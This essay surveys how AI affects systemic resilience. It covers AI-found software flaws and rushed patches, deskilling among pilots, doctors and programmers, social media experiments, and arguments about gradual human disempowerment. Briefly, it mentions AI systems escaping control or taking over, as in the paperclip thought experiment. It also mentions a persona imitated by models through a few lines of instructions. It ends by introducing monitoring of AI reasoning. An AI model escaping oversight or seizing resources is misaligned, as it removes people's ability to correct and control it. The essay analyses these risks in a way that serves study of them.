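AI tools are now good at finding flaws that people have overlooked for years. In November 2024 Google reported that AI-assisted testing had found 26 flaws in open-source software. One of them, in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL, had probably been there for two decades.

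Discoveries of software flaws have since risen sharply. Software makers and researchers published 5,045 flaws in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, according to Google's threat researchers, cited in Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Nobody knows how much of the increase is due to AI, since public records have no standard way to mark an AI discovery, and large cloud companies often fix such flaws in their own systems without listing them. The figures also don't separate old code from new, and more than 1,500 of the flaws published in 2026 were in AI-related software, much of it only a few years old.

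The flaws that Google credited AI with finding were more serious on average. Half would let an attacker run programs on someone else's machine, compared with 26 percent of the other flaws. Google rated 39 percent of the AI-found flaws as low risk and 58 percent as medium, compared with 69 and 28 percent of the others. About 3 percent of each group was rated higher, so AI had not found an unusual share of the worst flaws. Google thinks the difference is largely because researchers often point their tools at critical systems.

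Attackers are exploiting more flaws too. Google saw them use 141 of the flaws between January and August 2026, more than in all of 2025, but only one in every 431 flaws published that year. Most of the growth probably came from flaws that were already public, which attackers may be using AI to exploit sooner. The number they used before a fix existed rose only from 8 a month to 11, although Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) gives 22 for August alone. Such counts depend heavily on who collects them. The security firm VulnCheck counted 1,363 flaws exploited in 2026 by mid-November.

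Defenders and attackers can also use the same discovery. An AI research agent found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Within four days of the flaw's publication, one group of attackers was using it, and within a week five more were. Google called such cases an early indicator, not yet an established trend.

Finding flaws faster can both help and hurt security. By the formula for the lifetime of flaws, if AI halved the average lifetime from 2.5 years to 1.25, about 200 of 1,000 flaws in old code would remain after two years, instead of 450. But programmers would have to fix about 550 in the first year, instead of 330, and their customers would have to install the fixes. A device that no longer gets updates becomes easier to attack with each published flaw. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy US national security adviser, thinks AI helps defenders more than attackers. That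 seems plausible for companies that can repair their systems quickly, but much less so for someone with an old phone.

### The outages of November 2026

A hurried repair can itself cause a failure. In mid-November 2026, a series of faults interrupted Microsoft's email service, American flights, several large banks and some of Apple's services. According to *Patch Me If You Can* (Kuo, 2026), the operators blamed ordinary causes, including a network upgrade, a router and a software release.

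The causes of recent tech outages remained unclear, but cybersecurity experts and US officials thought the rush to install security fixes was probably a major factor, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio said companies' fixes were sometimes causing short-term disruption. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told a congressional committee that nothing so far indicated the outages were connected. He added that old equipment was aging much faster because computer systems were becoming faster and more capable. These statements don't prove that repairs to old systems caused any particular outage.

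Organizations face pressure to repair software flaws quickly. The security firm Qualys counted more than 1,200 flaws that Microsoft dealt with in November, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025. Yuval Itzchakov, who runs technology at another security company, said emergency fixes often go into essential systems within hours, without the full cycle of tests.

It therefore matters which fixes an organisation rushes. Suppose a bank has 1,000 fixes to install, and a rushed fix has a 0.5 percent chance of causing an outage while a fully tested one has a 0.05 percent chance. If the bank rushes them all, it can expect five outages. If it rushes only the 50 most urgent and tests the rest, it can expect fewer than one. The other 950 flaws stay unpatched for longer, but at Google's rate attackers would use only about two of them anywhere in the world, and fewer if the bank has chosen its 50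 well. The outage rates are invented, and one break-in may do far more damage than several outages, but attackers exploit so few flaws that rushing every fix is hard to justify.

### Common standards and diversity

In 2003 a group of security experts including Dan Geer and Bruce Schneier argued that Microsoft's dominance was a danger because one attack could work against almost every computer. Geer promptly lost his job at a security firm that had Microsoft as a client. For example, if ten hospitals in a city all use one computer system that fails on one day in 1,000, all ten will fail together about once every three years. If each hospital instead has its own system, which fails three times as often because fewer people test it, the hospitals will lose three times as many days in total. But if the failures are independent, three or more hospitals will be down on the same day less than once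 in 800 years, so patients can nearly always go elsewhere.

Real systems are rarely independent of one another. Ten different products may all contain OpenSSL, in which researchers found a memory error in 2014. The error, known as Heartbleed, affected about half a million secure websites. The shared code also made the repair easier, because one small group of programmers could write a fix for everybody. Diversity can also make a single organisation less safe. A company that runs five kinds of software has five sets of flaws to fix, and an attacker may need only one flaw to get in.

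A common standard is particularly valuable in encryption, because a method that only a few people have examined is likely to contain mistakes. In 2022 two researchers broke SIKE, one of the quantum-resistant methods that NIST was still considering, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. Because the competition was open, they did so before the world depended on SIKE. The episode also supports having a backup method. NIST has chosen a second method for agreeing on keys, HQC, which uses different mathematics in case someone finds a weakness in ML-KEM. It expects to finish that standard in 2027, according to La Opinión's *Criptografía poscuántica*. NIST also allows organisations to combine an old method with a new one so that an attacker has to break both, although this takes more computing power.

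Some diversity is possible even within a common standard. Modern operating systems place programs at different points in memory each time they run, which makes it harder for one attack to work on every machine. Organisations can also install the same update at different times. CrowdStrike now uses staged releases for updates like the one that failed. If it had first sent that update to 1 percent of the affected computers and noticed the crashes before continuing the release, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. A delay of a few hours gives attackers a little more time, but even the fastest group in the BeyondTrust case may have needed as long as four days.

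## How reliance on technology changes skills and shared judgement

When a CrowdStrike update crashed hospital computers in July 2024, some staff went back to paper records, which they could do only because they still knew how. People's skills are part of a sociotechnical system, and a reliable technology can slowly change them. It can also change how a population learns about a threat and decides what to do.

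### How a reliable tool weakens skills

People keep a skill by using it. When a tool does a job well, they do the job less often themselves, and newcomers may never learn it. Results stay good while the tool works, so people have little reason to notice the loss of skill. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the easy parts of a job and leave people to handle whatever the machine cannot. An operator who seldom practises then has to take over when the work is hardest. The operator is also supposed to check the machine, which takes much of the same knowledge as doing the job.

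Losing a skill is different from never learning it. A pilot who rarely lands by hand may get worse at it but can improve again with practice. A trainee who has always relied on automation would have to learn the skill from scratch, and once enough experienced people retire, there may be nobody left to teach it. If careers last 40 years and newcomers stop learning to work without automation, after 10 years a quarter of the workforce will never have learned to, and after 20 years half, even though the employer's results may improve throughout.

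Delegating a skill to technology is often harmless. Few drivers can start an engine with a hand crank, but a driver whose electric starter fails can call a mechanic. Giving up a skill becomes dangerous when someone will need it in a hurry, or when people need it to judge whether the tool is right.

### Airline pilots

In June 2009 ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors of an Air France Airbus over the Atlantic. The autopilot switched off, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up until the wings stalled. The aircraft hit the sea less than five minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators found that the airline had never trained the two co-pilots to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings. They seem to have lacked this skill, which the autopilot had given them little reason to need before.

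Simulator tests of pilots' manual skills have had mixed results. Casner and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and reduced the automation. Most could still control the aircraft and read the instruments well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display, working out the next step of the route and noticing failed instruments. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) asked 126 pilots to fly a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, kept to the approach path less accurately than short-haul pilots.

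Neither team followed the same pilots over time, and long-haul pilots also fly different aircraft, so these results are only indirect evidence of decline. Automation has probably prevented many more deaths than it has caused. Airline travel is far safer than it was in the 1970s, though better engines, navigation and training have also helped.

### Doctors who use AI to find polyps

A study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* raised the same worry about medicine, and Fortune (2025) cited aviation as a precedent. In a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Four Polish centres introduced such a system in late 2021 and used it only on some days.

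In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before an AI system was introduced (795) and the three months after (648). The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, a drop of 6 points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

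The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience. They probably did not forget what an adenoma looks like in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less while AI was helping them. If this is right, the doctors kept their knowledge but lost a habit of attention.

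The drop may also have had nothing to do with AI. The centres did nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they could take more patients from the waiting list. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences between the patients probably remained. She also notes that the study has no figures for how long doctors spent examining the bowel. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

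Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
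| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while it was on, and neither group ended up significantly better or worse than it began. But the study was too small to rule out a moderate loss. Within its margin of error, the experienced doctors could have fallen to about 23 percent or risen to about 31 percent. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

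Both results may be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any lapse may be temporary once doctors stop using AI. But *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) found no decline at a Japanese centre that kept using AI in half its rooms for three years. Doctors there may have been improving with experience, which would hide a small loss of skill.

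Even if the Polish drop was real, patients could still gain overall. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 percent of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7 percent without it. Suppose AI adds 8 points when it is on, and the habit of using it costs 6 points when it is off. If a hospital uses AI for a share *a* of its patients, the average change in detection is

8*a* − 6(1 − *a*)

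This is positive when *a* is above 43 percent. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some of the 8 points arose because doctors in the trials did worse than usual without AI. If so, *a* would have to be higher.

At 99 percent use, the average rises by almost 8 points, and the loss in the other 1 percent barely affects it. But if one fault disables the AI in every hospital on the same day, every patient that day gets the weaker examination. Hospitals can postpone colonoscopies until the system works again, but some tasks, such as landing a plane, can't be delayed for long.

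### Students and programmers

Younger people may be more at risk than experienced doctors because they are still learning their skills. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. Some practised mathematics with ordinary GPT-4, some with a version designed to give hints instead of answers, and some with only their books and notes.

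During practice, the students with ordinary GPT-4 scored 48 percent higher than those with books, and the students with the hint version scored 127 percent higher. On a later exam without AI, the students who had used ordinary GPT-4 scored 17 percent lower than those who had used books, although they did not think they had learned less. The hint version largely removed this loss but did not raise exam scores. The experiment covered only four sessions at one school, and GPT-4 got many of the problems wrong, so it is uncertain how far the figures apply to newer systems.

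In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 professional programmers to complete two short tasks with a code library that none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. This half did not finish the tasks significantly faster, and in a quiz afterwards, without AI, they scored 4.15 points out of 27 lower than the other half. That is about 15 percent of the marks, though the paper reports 17 percent.

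The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to check code that an AI has written. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI, and probably learned from fixing them.

Some people learned well with AI. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the participants by how they had used it:

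| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Asked it again and again to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% |
| Began with questions, then let it write everything | 4 | 35% |
| Let it write all the code from the start | 4 | 39% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% |
| Let it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% |

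These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the AI, so the programmers who asked for explanations may have been more curious or able to begin with. The study shows that people can finish a task without learning from it, but the session took only about an hour, so it doesn't show what happens to a programmer over ten years.

Convenience seems to make the less useful habits more common. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found in an experiment with logic puzzles that people asked for AI help more often when it cost them less, and that those who asked did worse once the help was removed. Some of them may have asked because they were already struggling. Shen and Tamkin had trouble keeping people from using AI. In their first trial run, 35 percent of the participants who were supposed to work without it used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after a stricter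 warning.

Employers may not be able to tell who has learned, since two programmers with very different skills can hand in the same AI-assisted work. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice suggested reliance on AI generally improved more slowly, except those who had reached major contests that ban AI. This is probably because such contests select people who use AI to practise more rather than to avoid practising.

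### How a society recognises a threat

A more observant colleague can correct a doctor who misses an adenoma, but there may be nobody to correct a whole society that misjudges a threat. Governments often can't act on a warning until millions of people believe it.

*Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020) defines epistemic security as a society's ability to reliably avert threats to the processes by which people produce, distribute and assess reliable information. In a pandemic, for example, scientists have to identify the disease and find out how it spreads, their findings have to reach the public, and people have to tell those findings apart from rumours.

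Technology can strengthen one of these processes and weaken another. International Security Journal's *Exploring epistemic security* argues that good information is now so easy to make accessible that the world is, in this respect, "more epistemically secure than ever before". Seger and colleagues are more concerned with how people assess what reaches them. Publishers who compete for attention may prefer a striking claim to an accurate one. Close-knit groups can form around a belief and reject whatever challenges it, and new media make it harder to judge whether a source deserves trust. CSER, the Cambridge research centre where several of these researchers worked, says that false claims about cures and face coverings made it harder to coordinate the public response to COVID-19.

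Seger and colleagues developed their account in workshops on invented crises. It offers plausible mechanisms but does not measure how strong they are or whether they are getting worse. *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (Seger, 2026) adds that realistic fake content and falling trust in government and the news media are making epistemic security harder to defend.

Shared sources of information have the same weakness as shared software. Suppose 101 people vote on whether a threat is real, and each has a 60 percent chance of being right. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. If they all take their opinion from one source that is right 60 percent of the time, the majority will be right only 60 percent of the time. A shared source is an advantage when it is much more reliable than the people who use it, as a good weather service is.

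The effect of a shift in opinion depends on how many people a response needs. Measles stops spreading only when about 95 percent of a population is immune. If rumours reduce the share of parents willing to vaccinate their children from 96 to 94 percent, the disease can return. A law that 70 percent of voters support would easily survive the same two-point drop.

### Experiments on social media feeds

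Facebook, Instagram and X use algorithms to choose which posts each person sees first. Researchers have tried changing that order to measure its effect on politics. Around the 2020 American election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics on several large experiments. The results appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in 2023.

In an experiment with more than 20,000 users on each platform, Guess and colleagues gave some people a feed that showed the newest posts first. Over three months, these people spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes and knowledge hardly changed. In another experiment, the researchers removed reshared posts from some Facebook feeds. People then knew less about the news, but their opinions did not measurably change. Nyhan and colleagues cut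 the posts that people saw from like-minded sources by about a third, again with no measurable effect on attitudes.

Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Meta had taken emergency measures against misinformation around the election. The normal feed therefore contained less misinformation than usual for part of the first experiment, which makes it a poor guide to what the algorithm does in ordinary months.

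An experiment on X did find that changing what users saw affected their feelings towards the other party. Piccardi and colleagues (*Science*, November 2025) recruited 1,256 users during the 2024 election campaign and reordered their feeds with a browser extension, which did not need the company's cooperation. They used a language model to identify posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic acts. Users who saw fewer of these posts for ten days warmed towards the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more cooled by about 2 points. According to the researchers, Americans' feelings had taken about three years to change that much.

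The results differ partly because the experiments changed different things. Putting the newest posts first alters a feed in many ways at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the kind of post most likely to make people angry. They also measured feelings towards opponents right after ten days of exposure, and nobody knows how long the change in feelings lasted.

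Another experiment on X, published by Gauthier and colleagues in *Nature* in 2026, is a small example of path dependence. They assigned almost 5,000 American users to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the algorithm moved towards more conservative positions on some issues, but people who switched away from it did not move back. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those activists after it was turned off. If this happens on other platforms, experiments that turn an algorithm off will underestimate the effect of first turning it on.

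### What short experiments leave out

Most people in these experiments had used the platforms for years, so changing their feeds for three months could not show how those earlier years had affected them or how teenagers first form their views.

The researchers also changed individual participants' feeds but not those of friends, journalists and politicians. If politicians learn that angry posts spread furthest, they may also become angrier in speeches and on television, which reach people who have never opened an account. An experiment that compares individuals within one country cannot detect this effect, because it reaches both the people whose feeds were changed and those whose feeds were not.

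Short-term effects are also hard to extrapolate. If the 2-point change on X repeated every ten days, it would reach 73 points in a year, which is absurd on a 100-point scale. The effect must level off or fade, but a ten-day experiment cannot show when. A harm that builds up too slowly to measure in three months could still be large after twenty years, but the lack of a measurable effect is not evidence that such a harm exists.

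### Tools that improve judgement

Some technologies clearly help people notice threats. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, a review of 48 randomised trials with 38,986 patients, found that several AI systems helped doctors detect more adenomas, with one increasing detection by 26 percent. The benefit for patients is less certain. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* reports that in centres where detection rates were already high, the extra adenomas were mainly very small, and doctors found about as many advanced ones with AI as without.

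AI can also help people make forecasts. Schoenegger and colleagues asked 991 people to predict things such as prices and political events. Those who could consult a capable language model were roughly a quarter more accurate than those given a weaker model that made no forecasts. This is encouraging, but the evidence is thin because each person answered only six questions.

In a 2024 study in *Science*, Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator for group deliberation with more than 5,000 people in Britain. The mediator read the opinions of a small group on a divisive question and drafted a statement that all of them might accept. Participants preferred its drafts to those of a human mediator 56 percent of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. Nobody has shown that this works in a real crisis, when people are frightened and some of them want the discussion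 to fail. If every group relied on the same mediator, its mistakes would affect all of them at once.

### Claims of general decline

Some commentators have drawn much broader conclusions. FutureEd, writing about a June 2026 working paper that had not yet passed peer review, described growing evidence that "cognitive surrender" to AI is becoming commonplace among students. Students may well be learning less, but nobody has measured this across a whole country. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that controlled experiments can measure learning, but only in small groups. Records of AI use cover what millions of people do with AI, but don't measure what they learn. The paper raises the same concern about students, but says that current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning at scale.

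There is even less evidence that relying on technology damages the brain. Zhou mentions an experiment in which people who wrote essays with ChatGPT showed the lowest neural engagement. Lower engagement is expected when people hand over part of a task, and it does not mean they have become less able to write.

The evidence also does not establish that social media caused political polarisation. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2017) found that in the two decades to 2016, polarisation in the United States grew most among the groups least likely to use the internet, such as people over 75. In a later comparison of twelve rich democracies over four decades, they found that hostility between parties grew fastest in the United States and fell in several countries, including Germany and Sweden. All twelve had the internet, so it cannot be the whole explanation. It may still contribute, even among older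 Americans who never go online, because they can watch television news made by people who do.

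## Whether gradual AI adoption could weaken society's defences

The studies of doctors, students and social media users measured small changes over weeks or months. Some researchers think such changes could add up as AI spreads, until a society could no longer handle a threat it would once have survived. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) sorts AI's possible lasting effects into changes in science, cooperation, power, values and "epistemics", the ways people form and check their beliefs. Clarke and Whittlestone say it is far from clear whether these effects will be good or bad for humanity.

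Three arguments describe how AI could lead to existential catastrophe gradually. Most writing about AI and existential catastrophe concerns faster routes, such as a system far more capable than any human escaping control. Each of the three arguments fails if any of its premises is false, and each depends on decisions about AI that people can still make differently.

### AI as a risk factor

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, applied Ord's concept of a risk factor to AI that already existed or was close to release. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

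1. AI changes the balance of power between states, companies and citizens, and it changes what information people see.
2. These changes make it harder for governments to cooperate and for the public to agree on what is happening.
3. Without that cooperation and agreement, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change are harder to prevent or contain.
4. AI therefore raises the probability of existential catastrophe, even if nobody ever builds a system as capable as a human.

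They give several examples of changes in power. When Australia proposed in 2021 to make online platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country. Amazon's doorbell-camera company, Ring, had partnerships with more than 2,000 American police departments. Two nuclear powers that believe they are in a race to develop AI may neglect safety and trust each other less, which could make a first strike more likely.

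They share Seger and colleagues' worry that competition for attention and the spread of false claims weaken a society's response to a crisis. They add that convincing fake videos help liars, who can dismiss genuine recordings as fake.

In the formula *p* = *c* × *g* × *e*, a technology that raised each factor by 5 percent would raise *p*, the probability of extinction, by about 16 percent, while one that lowered each by 5 percent would cut it by about 14 percent. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen show how AI could act as a risk factor, but they accept that it could also help with many of the same dangers, and they do not try to work out the net effect.

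Some of the proposed links are weaker than others. Most of the experiments on Facebook and Instagram feeds found no measurable change in political attitudes, and the experiments on X found modest changes. For the climate link, the cited estimate is that training a single language model released 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide. A 1 GW coal plant emits that much in under 40 minutes, although companies have since trained far larger models. The link from international rivalry to nuclear war seems stronger, since governments treat AI as a military asset.

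Much of the harm to information comes from platforms' decision to rank posts by how well they hold people's attention, which brings in advertising revenue. Platforms could rank posts by other standards. Likewise, police can use AI surveillance only if someone buys the system and the law allows it.

### Many small disruptions and one trigger

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, *Philosophical Studies*, 2024) contrasts a "decisive" route to catastrophe with an "accumulative" one. The standard example of the decisive route is Bostrom's thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine, told to make as many paperclips as possible, takes over the world's resources to do so.

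| | Decisive catastrophe | Accumulative catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One superintelligent system | Many AI systems, each causing local damage |
| How damage spreads | Through almost every part of society | Through particular groups of connected systems |
| Pace | Sudden | Gradual, until a trigger causes a collapse |

The accumulative argument starts from the premise that AI causes many separate problems, none of them existential. Because economic, political and military systems depend on one another, trouble in one makes trouble in the others worse. For example, a government that increases surveillance may provoke resistance and respond with more surveillance. Each disruption leaves society less able to correct the next. Eventually, a shock that society could once have absorbed causes a permanent collapse.

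Kasirzadeh illustrates this with "MISTER", a scenario set in 2040 and named after manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and fake content has made public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash. People riot, and order is harder to restore because they no longer trust what they hear. Governments are too busy at home to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

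The scenario makes the mechanism easy to follow, but it is a thought experiment, and she assigns no probability to it. Its trigger, a simultaneous blackout on three continents, would be a disaster even for a healthy society, so it is hard to tell how much of the collapse is due to the earlier damage.

She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can become global. The pandemic supports her claim about how shocks spread, but it is poor evidence that such shocks cause permanent collapse, because most economies and supply chains recovered within a few years.

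The premise about declining resilience has some independent support. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's systemic environmental risks, notes that resilience often relies on diversity and redundancy, which tend to conflict with short-term efficiency. For example, a hospital that uses AI to cut its stock of masks from two months' supply to one week's saves money in ordinary years but runs out early in an epidemic. The hospital could instead set the same software to keep at least two months' supply. Whether AI erodes resilience therefore depends partly on what its users ask it to optimise, and on whether they keep a way of working without it.

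*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) extends the idea to everyday conversations with AI. It argues that people easily overlook such harms because no single event clearly breaks a rule. Its scenario, like Kasirzadeh's, is an illustration, and the paper offers no evidence that it is happening.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, begin with the question of why institutions serve people at all. They make six claims:

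1. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. They do so partly because people steer them, for instance by voting, and partly because they cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces people in that work, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where an institution already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those outcomes more effectively.
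5. A loss of influence in one institution leads to losses in others, as when a company uses its profits to change the law.
6. People could end up permanently unable to command resources or affect events.

In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. Businesses make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people earn that money by doing work that businesses need. If AI made the economy ten times larger while consumer spending fell from 70 to 14 percent of it, people could buy twice as much as before but would have far less say in what the economy produced. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It would become absolute if AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many could no longer afford necessities.

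States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gave even some autocratic governments a reason to educate their citizens. In South Korea and Taiwan, democracy followed about two generations later. Soldiers and police can also refuse to attack a crowd, which limits what a ruler can do. A government that collected its taxes from AI companies and automated its police would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

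Countries that live on oil revenue provide a partial test of how AI revenue might affect governments. Kulveit and colleagues cite research on these "rentier states", which can become less responsive to citizens because they need less tax money from them. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. If AI revenue works like oil revenue, the institutions a country has before the money arrives may strongly affect whether its government stays responsive to citizens.

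Culture is the hardest of the three to measure. In the past, an ideology that destroyed its followers also destroyed its means of spreading. AI could weaken that limit by creating and passing on ideas without human followers. One small precedent, which did little harm, is "Sydney", an erratic personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. News stories and posts about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and users found that a few lines of instructions could get other companies' models to imitate it.

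One institution may not be able to correct another, because a declining need for people weakens all of them at once. If AI takes people's jobs, the government can tax AI's owners and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens would then depend on the state for money while the state no longer depended on them. In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit says that proposals to have one institution correct another are each reasonable but treat institutions in isolation.

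The argument is strongest on incentives. A company that insists on human decisions may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a country that limits AI may fall behind its rivals. The argument is weaker on how far AI will replace people, because the third claim applies fully only if AI can do nearly all work better and more cheaply than people. The group also published the argument as a position paper at a leading machine-learning conference in 2025, but it still rests on history and economic reasoning, with no test of the whole chain of claims.

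Employers can still use AI to assist workers without replacing them, and governments can require a person to make certain decisions or stop AI systems from owning property. Kulveit and colleagues discuss several such limits but expect most to be temporary, because the more money a limit costs, the harder companies will try to get around it. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

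### Who would lose power, and for how long

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* predicts instead that if AI systems do what their owners want, power would pass to a small group of people rather than away from humanity as a whole. The result might feel much the same to everyone else, but the remedy would be different. A society would need competition law, public oversight and wider ownership to guard against a few powerful owners, but it would have no one to regulate if nobody were in control.

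Matthew Barnett, in a comment on Kulveit's forum post about the paper, asked whether a peaceful decline in human power has to be bad. Groups often lose relative power as economies grow. Aristocrats lost influence during the industrial revolution, and few people now regret it. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because aristocrats could still work and were protected by property laws that the newly rich also wanted. It is much less certain that AI-run businesses would need laws that protect human property.

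David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, discussed this in an interview with Robert Wiblin. He said that kings once had absolute power, and many ended up as figureheads with little room to act. He thought people might still keep their property in a machine economy, since keeping them alive would cost very little, but he did not think this was certain.

A loss of power would also have to be permanent to count as an existential catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates three steps: important authority passes to AI, people lose meaningful influence, and they lose every realistic way of regaining it. Each step needs its own evidence, because even a great deal of evidence about the first would settle little about the last. For example, if the steps had invented chances of 80, 50 and 10 percent, each assuming the earlier ones had happened, the chance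 of all three would be 4 percent.

### Resistance and correction

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for describing societies that slide towards catastrophe with little resistance. In their scenarios, he says, feedback always makes matters worse. He expects real people to form opinions about what is happening to them, organise and push back.

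Workers have resisted new technology many times. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike partly to win rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers whose jobs AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise than the machine breakers did.

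Jedlička also doubts that AI will spread evenly. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, while China's government tightly controls both its companies and what people can say about them. These differences make a single worldwide path to disempowerment less likely. Some people will defend AI because their jobs depend on it or because they are attached to an AI companion. He thinks conflict between AI's defenders and opponents could redirect the technology before it reaches its most advanced form, a possibility he calls a "social singularity".

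His criticism is largely fair, though overstated. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and asks when corrective feedback could no longer contain the damage. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, protests and revolution, and argue that AI would weaken all of them. But they give much more attention to how resistance might fail than to how it might succeed.

Resistance may not produce a better outcome, either. Jedlička notes that the machine breakers' direct effect was often short-lived and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order. He also accepts that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it. If resistance turned into civil conflict or a confrontation between states, it would add to the risks that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe.

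Much of this dispute comes down to whether a society repairs damage faster than the damage feeds on itself. Let *D* be the damage so far, *a* the new damage that AI causes each year, *r* the rate at which existing damage creates more, and *k* the rate at which people repair it. Then

*D* next year = *D* + *a* + *rD* − *kD*

If *k* is larger than *r*, the damage levels off at *a*/(*k* − *r*). Otherwise it grows without limit. In the table, damage starts at zero, and the values of *a* (2 units) and *r* (10 percent) are invented.

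| Years | Damage if people repair 15% a year | Damage if people repair 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.7 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 16 | 25 |
| 20 | 26 | 66 |
| 40 | 35 | 242 |

If a society cannot recover once damage passes 60 units, the second society reaches that point in year 19 and the first never does, yet the two look almost identical after three years. Nobody can measure social damage on a single scale, but in real societies too, a few years of reassuring data are compatible with either future.

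The repair rate can change too. Protest, new laws and better institutions may raise it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) suggests it could fall because governments keep responding to visible emergencies and neglecting losses that build up slowly, much as Rendall's presidents neglect nuclear risk. The paper treats this outcome as close to inevitable, but societies have sometimes dealt with slow dangers, such as the gases that damaged the ozone layer.

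### Whether people can read an AI's reasoning

Many current AI systems write out intermediate steps in ordinary language before they answer or act, and this design choice affects how much people can notice, and therefore repair, when something goes wrong. Developers adopted it mainly because it improved results, but it also lets a person or another program check the steps for signs of a problem. Researchers use "monitorability" to mean how much an overseer can learn this way.

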